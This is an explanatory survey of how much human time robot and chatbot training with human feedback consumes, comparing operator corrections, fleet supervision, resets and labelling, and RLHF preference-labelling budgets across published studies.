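Corrections can also mislead the robot. Suppose the robot drifts off course, and the operator takes over and finishes the task in 20 steps. The reward for success passes back through the operator's steps to the robot's last action before the takeover. That action gets a value of about 0.97²⁰, or 0.54, even though it would probably have led to failure without the operator.

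Luo and colleagues therefore warn operators against repeatedly making long corrections that end in success. These corrections cause the robot to overestimate the value of its actions, which can make training unstable, especially early on. In their experience, the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

That advice relies on the operator's judgment, so other researchers have changed the algorithm instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, treat each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the robot's. Their method, PACT, trains a second model on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. It uses this model to find the stretch before a takeover in which progress went backwards. It then calculates

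A = max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0),

where s is the situation at the takeover. A is positive only if the system still rates the robot's action above the operator's. PACT subtracts A from the learning target of the last action in the bad stretch, and a smaller amount from earlier ones. If the system valued the robot's action at 0.54 and the operator's at 0.40, for example, the last target would fall by 0.14. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from the one it replaced.

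### What the intervention rate leaves out

The PACT study reports run times and intervention rates for five tasks. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of hands-on time. Each cell below gives HIL-SERL first and PACT second.

| Task | Success | Run time (min) | Intervention rate | Estimated hands-on time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85% / 95% | 23.2 / 21.4 | 43.6% / 19.1% | 10.1 / 4.1 |
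| Insertion | 73% / 90% | 51.8 / 30.3 | 45.3% / 32.5% | 23.5 / 9.8 |
| Pick | 67% / 95% | 75.0 / 46.6 | 35.8% / 26.1% | 26.9 / 12.2 |
| Pick and place | 55% / 70% | 110.8 / 94.5 | 54.9% / 36.6% | 60.8 / 34.6 |
| Assembly | 10% / 62.5% | 142.6 / 122.1 | 56.0% / 47.2% | 79.9 / 57.6 |
| Average | 58.0% / 82.5% | 80.7 / 63.0 | 47.1% / 32.3% | 40.2 / 23.7 |

Calculated task by task, hands-on time averages 40 minutes for HIL-SERL and 24 for PACT, or 41% less with PACT. Multiplying the average training time by the average intervention rate gives about 38 and 20 minutes, which is too low because the longest tasks also tended to have the highest intervention rates.

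Attendance time fell by only 22%, from about 81 minutes under HIL-SERL to 63 under PACT. Nearly all of the saving was in steering, as the time the operator spent watching without steering only fell from about 40 minutes to about 39. An employer who pays for the whole session would save 22% of the labour cost, unless the operator could do other work while watching.

The intervention rate is a share of robot steps, so it leaves out the human time spent on watching, resets, scoring and recording demonstrations beforehand. If PACT's run times include resets, as HIL-SERL's do, the operator steered for less time than the table suggests but may have spent some of the difference putting objects back.

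HIL-SERL also did much worse here than in its creators' own tests, with 10% success on assembly after more than two hours. The arm, tasks and training times were different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it shows that the method doesn't reach 100% success in an hour or two in every setup.

### Corrections compared with demonstrations

An operator could instead spend the time recording more demonstrations. *Res-HIL* allows a rough comparison because it reports both how success changed with elapsed time and how long the demonstrations took to record.

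In Res-HIL, the robot first learns to imitate 20 demonstrations. The resulting policy then stays fixed, and a second policy learns an adjustment to add to each of its actions. When the operator takes over, the second policy learns the difference between the operator's action and the fixed policy's. The system also penalizes the robot's last three actions before a takeover by 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The penalties give the robot a warning signal before it fails but are too small to outweigh the reward for finishing.

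Recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for inserting a peg, 45 for fitting a vent lid and 60 for routing a cable. The table assumes that 20 demonstrations took a fifth as long and that the operator stayed throughout training. It leaves out the time to train the imitation policies.

| Task | 100 demonstrations, imitation only | 20 demonstrations and 10 min of corrected practice | 20 demonstrations and full practice |
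|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 30 min, 84% | 16 min, 100% | 26 min, 100% |
| Peg, hard | 30 min, 60% | 16 min, 64% | 51 min, 96% |
| Vent lid | 45 min, 80% | 19 min, 50% | 54 min, 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 60 min, 80% | 22 min, 66% | 57 min, 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 60 min, 92% | 22 min, 92% | 57 min, 100% |

On both cable tasks, full practice with corrections took slightly less human time than recording 100 demonstrations and gave better results. For the vent lid, it took 9 more minutes and raised success from 80% to 100%. Ten minutes was enough for the easy peg but not for the vent lid. The value of another ten minutes of a person's time therefore depends on both the task and how much the robot has already learned.

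How much the operator's corrections help depends on the method that learns from them. After ten minutes, HIL-SERL had reached 90% on the easy peg, 30% on the hard one and 10% on the vent lid. It never completed the cable tasks in 45 minutes of corrected practice. In a separate test on the easy peg, full Res-HIL reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the part that copies human actions, it reached only 20% in 30 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92%, and the operator had to keep intervening throughout.

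### How good the corrections are

These methods differ in how far they trust the operator. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, in 24 runs totaling about 200,000 steps, and controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. The researchers graded the corrections using value estimates from a reference policy they trained for each task by reinforcement learning.

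By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Participants usually stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, rather than after a single bad action, so the robot had already wasted some time by then.

The corrections were often poor. They scored lower than both the reference policy's actions and human demonstrations, and they did not consistently bring the robot closer to success. The actions the fully trained robot would have taken in the same situations generally scored at least as well as the corrections. Part of this gap may reflect a difference in approach, since a value estimate based on one trained policy could underrate a different approach that also works. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left and the robot from the right.

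The Q-OIL algorithm gives a bonus to steps under human control, because even a mediocre correction can show the robot where to explore. It keeps one value estimate with the bonus for choosing actions and another without it for estimating future reward. With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to make them. The bonus has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

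Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people train simulated robots with six different methods, in 48 runs. Q-OIL did best, and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the allotted steps. On a physical arm, with one operator and three tasks, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve two-armed robots that already had a pretrained model. After this training, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best alternative.

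Trust in the operator can also vary from one moment of a task to the next. In 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time but moved inconsistently where the task required precision. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the operator's typical action only where operators are consistent:

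|π(s) − β(s)| ≤ κσ(s).

π(s) is the robot's action in situation s, β(s) is the operator's average action in that situation, σ(s) is how much the operator's actions vary, and κ sets how tight the limit is overall. The robot has to imitate the operator where σ is small, but can follow its own value estimates where σ is large. The system learns a separate weight for each situation and raises it when the robot's action goes outside the limit.

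Compared with HIL-SERL, SiLRI at least halved the time needed to reach 90% success, saving 18 minutes. If an operator has to be there throughout, it also saves that much of the operator's time.

### Automating the corrections

A more radical way to save human time is to have software make the corrections. Liu et al.'s AutoSERL bases them on a single demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back, but never to an earlier point on the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system turns them off permanently.

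Liu et al. measured how long training took to reach 50 successes in 50 attempts. AutoSERL took 33 minutes to learn to hang up a hanger, 25 for a roll of correction tape and 35 for a spoon, while HIL-SERL took 48, 60 and 70. The two tied on plug insertion and opening a drawer, and HIL-SERL was 2 minutes faster on USB insertion. Every attempt started from the same position, which suits a method that follows one recorded path. A person still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure, although a classifier like HIL-SERL's might do this instead.

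The system has to stop intervening at the right time, because too much intervention can harm learning even when no human is involved. When Liu et al. left the interventions on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute the decline to the robot relying too much on correction and to the system misclassifying small, careful movements as being stuck.

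In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to recognise when the robot has stopped making progress. The model adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and gives the total less weight as the task nears completion. One bad moment is not enough to trigger a correction, which fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues observed in people. When the total gets too high, the system looks up a similar failure in a memory of past interventions, and a recovery policy moves the robot towards the successful state that followed that failure.

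Average success across five tasks rose from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88% with UniIntervene. The average share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, which Deng and colleagues report as 57% fewer human interventions. The 57% is a reduction in that share, not in the number of takeovers or in hours. The memory also draws on earlier interventions, so people do some of the work before the run in which the share is measured. Deng and colleagues say that people still need to supervise the robot for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

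*UniIntervene++*, by an overlapping group of researchers, chooses between three controllers during training: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers it back towards a demonstrated path, and a program that plans movements for the specific task. It regularly has the robot work without help to check how much it has learned. The study compared all four methods on the same five tasks.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success |
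|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

AutoSERL needed almost no human help while learning to insert a tube, but people controlled a third of the steps while it learned to fold a towel. In a ring-transfer task, its gripper once closed without catching the ring. The system returned the arm to the demonstrated path and carried on with an empty gripper, because it had no step for retrying the grasp. UniIntervene++ could reopen the gripper and try again, but it relied on a task-specific program. When researchers removed that program in tests on two tasks, the robot learned neither. The intervention rate does not include the work of preparing such a program.

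Intervention rates are also hard to compare between studies. In whiteboard wiping with the same model of arm, HIL-SERL's rate was 30.5% in the UniIntervene study and 63.11% in the later study, while UniIntervene's was 10.9% in both. So the apparent benefit of automation depends heavily on how often the operator intervened in the HIL-SERL runs.

Software still controlled many of the steps in UniIntervene++, and automatic and human interventions together made up 56.04% of the total. But people spent very little time steering. The shortest run, USB insertion, took 29 minutes and needed about 17 seconds of human steering. The longest, ring transfer, took 131 minutes and needed about 24 seconds. Takeovers came mostly early in training, when the robot was most likely to do something unsafe. If one person has to stand by for the entire run, each task still takes 29 to 131 minutes of their time,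 but someone who steers so briefly could watch several robots at once.

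## Robot fleets with few supervisors

The number of robots one person can look after depends on how long each robot can work alone, how long it needs a person when it stops, and how often several robots stop at the same time.

### How many robots one person can serve

Researchers in human-robot interaction call this number the *fan-out*. If a robot works alone for N minutes and then needs a person's attention for I minutes, the formula is

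fan-out = (N + I) / I.

A robot that works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention gives a fan-out of 10. That is a best case, because it assumes that the ten robots stop one after another, each just as the person becomes free. Real robots stop at irregular times, so the table below uses a standard queueing model in which the working time and the attention time vary randomly around these averages.

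| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 min | 8.8 |

With ten robots, nine should be working at any moment, but on average only 7.5 are. Sometimes no robot needs help and the supervisor has nothing to do, and at other times three robots stop together and two wait for help. Adding five more robots puts only 1.3 more to work.

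Early research on robot fleets therefore focused on which robot a person should help next. In 2022, Ryan Hoque, Lawrence Chen and colleagues introduced Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods that rank robots by how urgently they need help and send available supervisors to the most urgent. They also proposed a measure, *return on human effort*, which divides the fleet's total reward by the human effort spent on it. They tested the methods mainly on simulated robots, and each robot learned a single task. Later fleets operate in the real world and use *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

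### Two operators for twelve robots

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put two people, each with one job, in charge of twelve robots doing laboratory chores, such as placing a beaker in a refrigerator or moving four test tubes between racks.

The *teleoperator* corrects robots from a virtual-reality console. When a robot needs help, the console switches to that robot's cameras and the teleoperator steers it out of trouble. This skill can take weeks or months to learn. To insert a test tube, for example, the teleoperator has to slow down near the rack and lift the tube high enough to clear the hole, and do so consistently because the robots will copy these movements.

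The *floor operator* watches the robots, resets their workspaces and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot is about to fail. After many hours, the floor operator learns where the robots tend to go wrong and can set up those situations on purpose. The key presses also train a small model to recognise when a robot needs the teleoperator.

When two people supervise twelve robots, each hour of robot time takes 10 minutes of human attendance time, compared with 60 minutes when each robot has its own operator.

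Most of what the robots do happens without human control, and some of it is bad to copy. A robot that drops an object and picks it up again may still finish the task, but a policy that imitates the whole attempt also learns to drop things. Zhai and colleagues trained a second model, VLAC-CUT, to estimate from video how much of the task is complete. Its estimates range from −100 to 100, and a negative value means the situation is worse than at the start. The model uses these estimates to cut each attempt into stretches of progress, recovery, idling and movement towards failure. Training keeps the progress and recoveries and mixes them with the teleoperator's corrections and the original demonstrations in roughly equal parts.

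In each round, the researchers compared training on this mixture with training without the robots' own attempts. Both versions started from the same policy and used the same number of corrections.

| Task and round | Corrections | Success before | Corrections only | With cut attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, 1 | 201 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Refrigerator, 2 | 242 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
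| Microplate reader, 1 | 168 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Microplate reader, 2 | 134 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Test tubes, 1 | 352 | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Test tubes, 2 | 300 | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Magnetic stirrer, 1 | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Adding the cut attempts made the gain in success 1.5 to 3 times as large, or 2.2 times on average. The number of tasks completed per hour also rose more, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.4. The second round helped more than the first, probably because a better policy produces better attempts to learn from. After the first round, the robots had learned to recover from mistakes but still made them, so they took longer than before on three of the four tasks. The second round made them faster again on those tasks.

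All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test attempts per policy. If so, the smallest difference in the table, 45% against 40%, is a single attempt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from cutting the attempts, because no version trained on uncut ones. It also doesn't measure how much the division of labour saved, because both versions used the same two operators.

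Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as improvement per unit of human labour and time, which is close to return on human effort. In their experiments, however, they count corrections and give no log of operators' hours, so a ten-second correction counts the same as one that took a minute.

### Corrections in larger fleets

A robot fleet can shorten training without reducing the time people spend on it. In *SOP* (2026), up to ten two-armed robots send their attempts and any human corrections to a central computer, which returns an updated policy within seconds to tens of seconds. After three hours of practice, one shared policy succeeded in 94% of attempts at restocking shelves, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes.

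One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking shelves, two took 127 and four took 72. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more robot time in total. Human time would also rise by 65% if each robot had its own attendant, but would fall by 59% if one person could look after all four.

Practice was still a much better use of time than more demonstrations. For a policy trained on half the available data, 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80%. The tests used at most four robots, so the practice took at most 12 robot-hours, each of which raised success about 40 times as much as an hour of demonstrations. Practice reveals the mistakes a particular policy makes, which a demonstrator can't foresee.

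Corrections become harder to supply as the fleet grows. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robots with HG-DAgger, which learns by imitating human corrections, and kept the collection time per robot fixed. They tested each policy on two robots that had contributed no data. For packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 1.7% with one training robot to 65% with eight, but only to 67.5% with sixteen. For assembling a stool, success fell from 80% with eight robots to 63.3% with sixteen. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots, although the data also changed in other ways.

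Fleets also help by training a policy at more than one workstation. A policy that learns from one robot and one operator can fit their workstation so closely that it fails elsewhere. On a phone-charging task, training on one robot lowered success on the test robots from 15.8% to 0.8%.

### Learning from failed attempts

Robots can improve more with the same number of human corrections if they also learn from their own successes and failures. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its π\*0.6 model with RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, corrections and autonomous practice. A value model learns to predict, from any point in an attempt, how well the rest will go, and RECAP uses these predictions to label each action good or bad. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and at run time it is instructed to act like the good ones.

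Yu and colleagues built their own version of RECAP, in which every video frame before success costs one point. The advantage of the next 30 frames is then

A = (expected frames left before) − (expected frames left after) − 30.

If the value model predicts 300 more frames, and 30 frames later predicts 250, the advantage is 20, because the robot has made 50 frames' worth of progress in 30. The 30% of frames with the highest advantage count as good. Frames under human control always count as good, so the robot also learns from an operator's poor corrections.

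*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots. Four of the tasks involved restocking shelves, and the other four, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, typically took 3 to 5 minutes. The robots receive a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. The system treats human corrections as ordinary experience, and they earn a reward only if they lead to success. It learns the range of likely outcomes for each situation, because a single average would hide an approach that works well but rarely appears in the data. On the four long tasks, this raised the average score from 78% to 91%.

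The new method's average score rose from 88% before the fleet began practising to 95% after four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data. HG-DAgger and RECAP both scored 85%. These scores are only partly success rates, because human evaluators graded the long tasks by step, giving 1 point, half a point or nothing for each. A robot that failed one of eight steps every time would score 88% without ever completing the task.

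### Practice without new corrections

Yu and colleagues stopped correcting the robots once they had a reasonably good policy. In their approach, Collective Experience Learning, up to 96 robots practise on their own and improve a shared policy. People label each attempt a success or a failure, reset the workspace and watch for safety problems.

The policy learns by imitating successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts it practises most. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches and adds a second on either side of each. Every short sequence of actions has a weight that sets how often training uses it. After each search, the weight becomes

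new weight = 0.88 × old weight + overlap,

where the overlap is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside a matching stretch. A sequence that starts at 0.5 and lies wholly inside one match rises to 1.44, while one with no match falls to 0.44. Training then uses the matched sequence about three times as often. If robots keep failing to close the lid of the phone box, training will therefore concentrate on successful closings.

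With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, the method reached 86.7%. Without the search that makes this selection, the robots imitated all successes equally and reached 64.2%, below the 79.2% they started with.

Experts had done most of the teaching before autonomous practice began. Across the five tasks, average success was 36.3% after training on demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections and 97.3% after autonomous practice. On phone packing, it was 1.7%, 79.2% and 98.3%. The correction data for phone packing include 978 successful attempts, with people in control for 58.4% of the frames. At two to three minutes per attempt, people steered for about 19 to 29 hours, in addition to providing the original demonstrations.

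Autonomous practice let the robots outperform the human teleoperators who taught them. The six operators succeeded in 75% of their attempts to pack the phone, with individual rates ranging from 25% to 95%. A robot that imitates only successful attempts avoids copying the operators' failures.

The method also beat the researchers' version of RECAP on all five tasks, by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but the comparison is uneven. On phone packing, RECAP had 458 new attempts to learn from in addition to the earlier correction data, while the 96 robots produced 9,834. RECAP also ran for only one round here, though it normally runs for several.

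### Resets

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30. Faults such as lost network connections and full memory interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The fleet lost only 8.3 robot-hours to these faults, or 1.3% of the total, because the system restarted each failed robot separately while the others kept working. This figure may be slightly low, since four robots never resumed work after a memory fault at 17:17.

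The robots lost far more time waiting for people than they lost to faults. All 96 stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch, which was almost 12 times as much robot time as the faults took. During the rest of the day, an average of 65 robots were moving. Excluding faults, the others spent about 205 robot-hours on resets, labelling and waiting, or about 75 seconds per attempt.

Yu and colleagues do not state how many operators worked on the run, but these figures allow an estimate. The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, and someone had to label the result and reset the workspace after each one. If all 75 seconds were human work, about 30 people were busy at any moment, or one for every three robots. If the work took 30 seconds and the robots waited for the other 45, about 12 people were busy, or one for every eight robots.

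Irregular pauses would have slowed the fleet much more if the robots had worked in step instead of each at its own pace, because one slow reset would have delayed the other 95. The researchers replayed the recorded times under a rule that each policy update had to wait for one attempt from every robot. Under that rule, the fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts as it actually had. Replacing the pauses involving faults with each robot's typical pause raised the figure to 42%, and replacing every pause raised it to 78%.

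Resets also limit how many robots one floor operator can serve in HELP. After the last round of training, an attempt took 67 seconds on average for the refrigerator, 93 for the test tubes and 29 for the stirrer. By the fan-out formula, to serve twelve robots without making them wait, a floor operator must finish each reset in at most one-eleventh of the attempt time, or about 6 seconds for the refrigerator, 8 for the test tubes and 3 for the stirrer. An operator who has to walk over and move four test tubes back would probably need longer than 8 seconds, so some robots must have waited for resets unless the fleet ran well below full capacity.

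Better policies reduce the need for corrections but not for resets. Every attempt ends with a reset, whether it succeeds or fails, so faster robots need resets more often. In Collective Experience Learning, resets and labels also increase with the size of the fleet. The table estimates the number of resets and labels for phone packing by assuming each robot completed as many attempts as each robot in the 96-robot run.

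| Training robots | Success | Attempts to reset and label (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 410 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 820 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 1,640 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 3,280 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6,560 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 9,834 |

Going from 16 robots to 96 took about 8,200 more resets and labels and cut the failure rate from 13.3% to 1.7%. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure is. With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, so the human work in those runs was wasted.

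When a few people supervise many robots, the robots become the larger expense. At the illustrative prices of $30 an hour for a person and $20 for a robot, one operator costs more than the one arm they supervise. HELP's two operators would cost $60 an hour and its twelve robots $240. In the 96-robot run, 12 to 30 people would cost $360 to $900 an hour and the robots $1,920. But people still determine how much of the time the robots can work.

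### Labels

Labeling an attempt as a success or failure takes a person little time if they are about to reset the workspace anyway. HIL-SERL used an image classifier instead of a person, and HELP has a model that detects when a task is complete.

Labels that describe progress within an attempt take much longer. To train VLAC-CUT, annotators marked 464,446 moments in 35,230 robot videos. For each moment they gave a progress value and described what the robot was doing, why this helped or hurt, and how to correct it. Even at 30 seconds per moment, the labelling would have taken about 3,900 hours. The model can serve many tasks and robots, so the annotation time per training run falls as the model is reused. It is much better at recognising progress than setbacks. On a ranking measure where 100% is perfect, it scored 95.9% for steps forward and 39.5% for steps back, although the next best model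 scored only 22% for steps back.

### Which human task limits each system

| System | Robots | Human work during training | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 10 | Corrections, resets | Corrections |
| HELP | 12 | Corrections, resets | Corrections at first, then resets |
| Learning while Deploying | 16 | Occasional corrections, outcome labels, resets | Probably resets |
| Collective Experience Learning | 96 | Outcome labels, resets | Resets |

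RECAP isn't in the table because it is a training method that can run on fleets of different sizes. Where it relies on corrections, skilled operators are likely to be its limit. The same is likely true of SOP's main experiments, which used HG-DAgger and so needed people to show the robots what to do after a mistake. In HELP, early policies failed in 45% to 80% of attempts, far too often for one teleoperator to correct every failure on twelve robots. By the end they failed in 5% to 20%, and the floor operator's resets became the tighter constraint. Learning while Deploying can use failed attempts without a correction, but somebody still has to prepare the next attempt. HELP also requires a lot of detailed labelling work, but this happens before the run and doesn't hold up the robots.

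*SOP* reports attempts per hour without counting the time people spend resetting the workspace, so a working fleet would complete fewer attempts per hour than the paper reports. For some tasks, though, the robots can set up their own next attempt. SOP's laundry robots can take a garment from a basket, fold it and add it to a stack, so a person only has to refill the basket and clear the stack. The trained policies for folding laundry and assembling boxes ran continuously for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

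## Chat models trained on preference labels

A training environment for a chatbot is little more than a list of prompts, the questions and instructions that users send. No person has to reset it, because a program can give the chatbot a new prompt after each answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such an environment to train OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each episode consisted of a random customer prompt, one response and a score from the reward model.

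A model can write an answer in seconds, and can write many in parallel. A person has to read the prompt and two answers before choosing between them, which took about seven minutes per pair in one recent measurement. If the model needed 10 seconds for each answer, the person would spend about 21 times as long judging the pair as the model spent writing it.

People usually label preferences before reinforcement learning starts, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the chat model's outputs. The time they spend labeling therefore delays the start of a training run but doesn't slow the run itself.

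### The batch schedule

Developers usually work in rounds, labelling the newly trained model's answers before the next round begins. As in the Atari experiments, the reward model needs fresh labels as behaviour changes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that the first reward model is trained only on the initial model's answers, which are mostly poor, and calls repeated rounds effective but "expensive and time-consuming".

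In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when training continues without collecting fresh labels. They trained several models to write summaries, optimizing each more strongly than the last against the same reward model. As optimization increased, people liked the summaries better at first, then less and less. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

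The batches also help with quality control. In an earlier OpenAI project, labels arrived continuously during training, and labellers judged quality differently from the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches and worked more closely with labellers. Before a batch, researchers compared summaries themselves, wrote instructions and gave new labellers paid training. Afterwards, they checked how often labellers agreed and discussed difficult cases with them. They then fitted reward models with at least seven learning rates and three to ten random starting points, and kept the best. The time between two rounds therefore includes researchers' work and computation as well as labelling.

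Rounds can be short. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated Anthropic's models about once a week. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta updated its Llama 2 models on a similar schedule, and each round's training data also included 1.5 million existing open-source comparisons.

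### Human time in three early projects

| Project | Judgments | People | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 64,832 comparisons | at least 21 | thousands of hours |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | about 40 | 2,750 hours, if a ranking took 5 minutes |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 162,000 comparisons | about 20 did most of the early work | 2,600 hours at 57 seconds each, plus conversation time |

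The last two times are estimates. The 57 seconds come from a later study that used some of the same Anthropic conversations.

If "thousands" of hours in the Reddit project means somewhere from 2,000 to 9,000, each comparison took about 2 to 8 minutes. Labellers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguous wording but took extra time. They then compared the summaries and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale.

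If the 21 labellers who answered a survey about themselves did all the labelling, at 40 hours a week, it took them between two and eleven weeks. Reinforcement learning for the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days, which would be five days on 64 GPUs. Labelling therefore probably took longer than the final training run. During that run the model wrote a million summaries, about 15 for every comparison people had made.

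The project trained four successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Fewer than a quarter of the comparisons in the final set included a summary from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the labelling was therefore of summaries written by weaker models and Reddit users.

More labels brought diminishing returns. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. The last doubling would have taken at least 1,000 hours of human time. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8% and required no more labels.

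Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the human time per comparison. They usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from the same reading. They showed labellers K answers at once, with K between 4 and 9, and asked for a ranking. A ranking contains

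K(K − 1)/2

pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A labeller who compares two answers produces half a pair per answer read, while one who ranks nine produces four. The 33,000 rankings therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Those pairs aren't independent, because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. The pair count still overstates how much separate evidence the labellers provided.

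If each ranking took 5 minutes, the 40 contractors would have needed about 69 hours each, or less than two weeks of full-time work. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. A cluster sustaining 10 petaflop/s would have finished in six days. Pre-training GPT-3, the underlying model, had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so by their judgment feedback improved quality more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

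InstructGPT's labellers also wrote example answers for the model to imitate, which takes longer than comparing answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), collecting a comparison took a third as long as collecting a written summary. Once the researchers had 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, an hour spent on comparisons improved the model far more than an hour spent writing more summaries.

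### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. Over the roughly five weeks of weekly model updates, they produced 22,000 usable comparisons of helpfulness. At 57 seconds each, that is about 70 hours of judging a week, less than the work of two full-time people, so the judging alone can't have required a week between updates. The workers also had to write their side of each conversation, and the researchers had to train and install the new models.

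Workers sometimes had to wait for the machines. In an earlier phase, the system typically generated 16 replies and used a reward model to pick the best. Workers reported that this slowed conversations, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. Machine time therefore made human time more expensive, though the delay had little to do with judging.

Labels on newer models' replies were more useful for training. Bai and colleagues trained one model on 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally between the original model, the 16-reply system and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This shows that labelling better replies helps, but not how often a developer needs to update the model. The researchers also think their workforce probably improved over the project, which could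 account for some of the difference.

The labels also became harder to predict. The final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons from the original model, 70% from the 16-reply system and 67% from the updated models. As a chatbot improves, both replies in a comparison are more often good, so choosing between them may take people just as long but provide less information for training the reward model.

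### Seconds per comparison

The early projects mostly counted labels. Two recent studies timed individual judgments.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare long answers to difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average. Comparisons in which annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list took 455 seconds, only 9% longer.

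The additional work took little time because the annotators had already done the reading. They highlighted about 415 words per answer, so the answers were probably several hundred words long. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading two answers of 415 words takes about three and a half minutes, half of the total time. The annotators also had to read the question, consult the document and compare the answers' strengths.

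The language model that wrote the answers then revised them. It took the disliked passages in order and fixed one at a time, which produced a chain of versions:

a⁰ → a¹ → a² → … → a\*.

Each version forms a training pair with the one before it, and the newer version is treated as better. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so two answers gave 9.4 such pairs. The original comparison brought the total to 10.4. Human time per pair fell from 419 seconds to 44.

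The gain in quality depended little on the number of pairs. The table's Elo ratings, a scale also used to rank chess players, are based on people's comparisons of the trained models' answers.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| First revision only | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of single revisions | 277 | 1620 |
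| All single revisions | 1,303 | 1634 |

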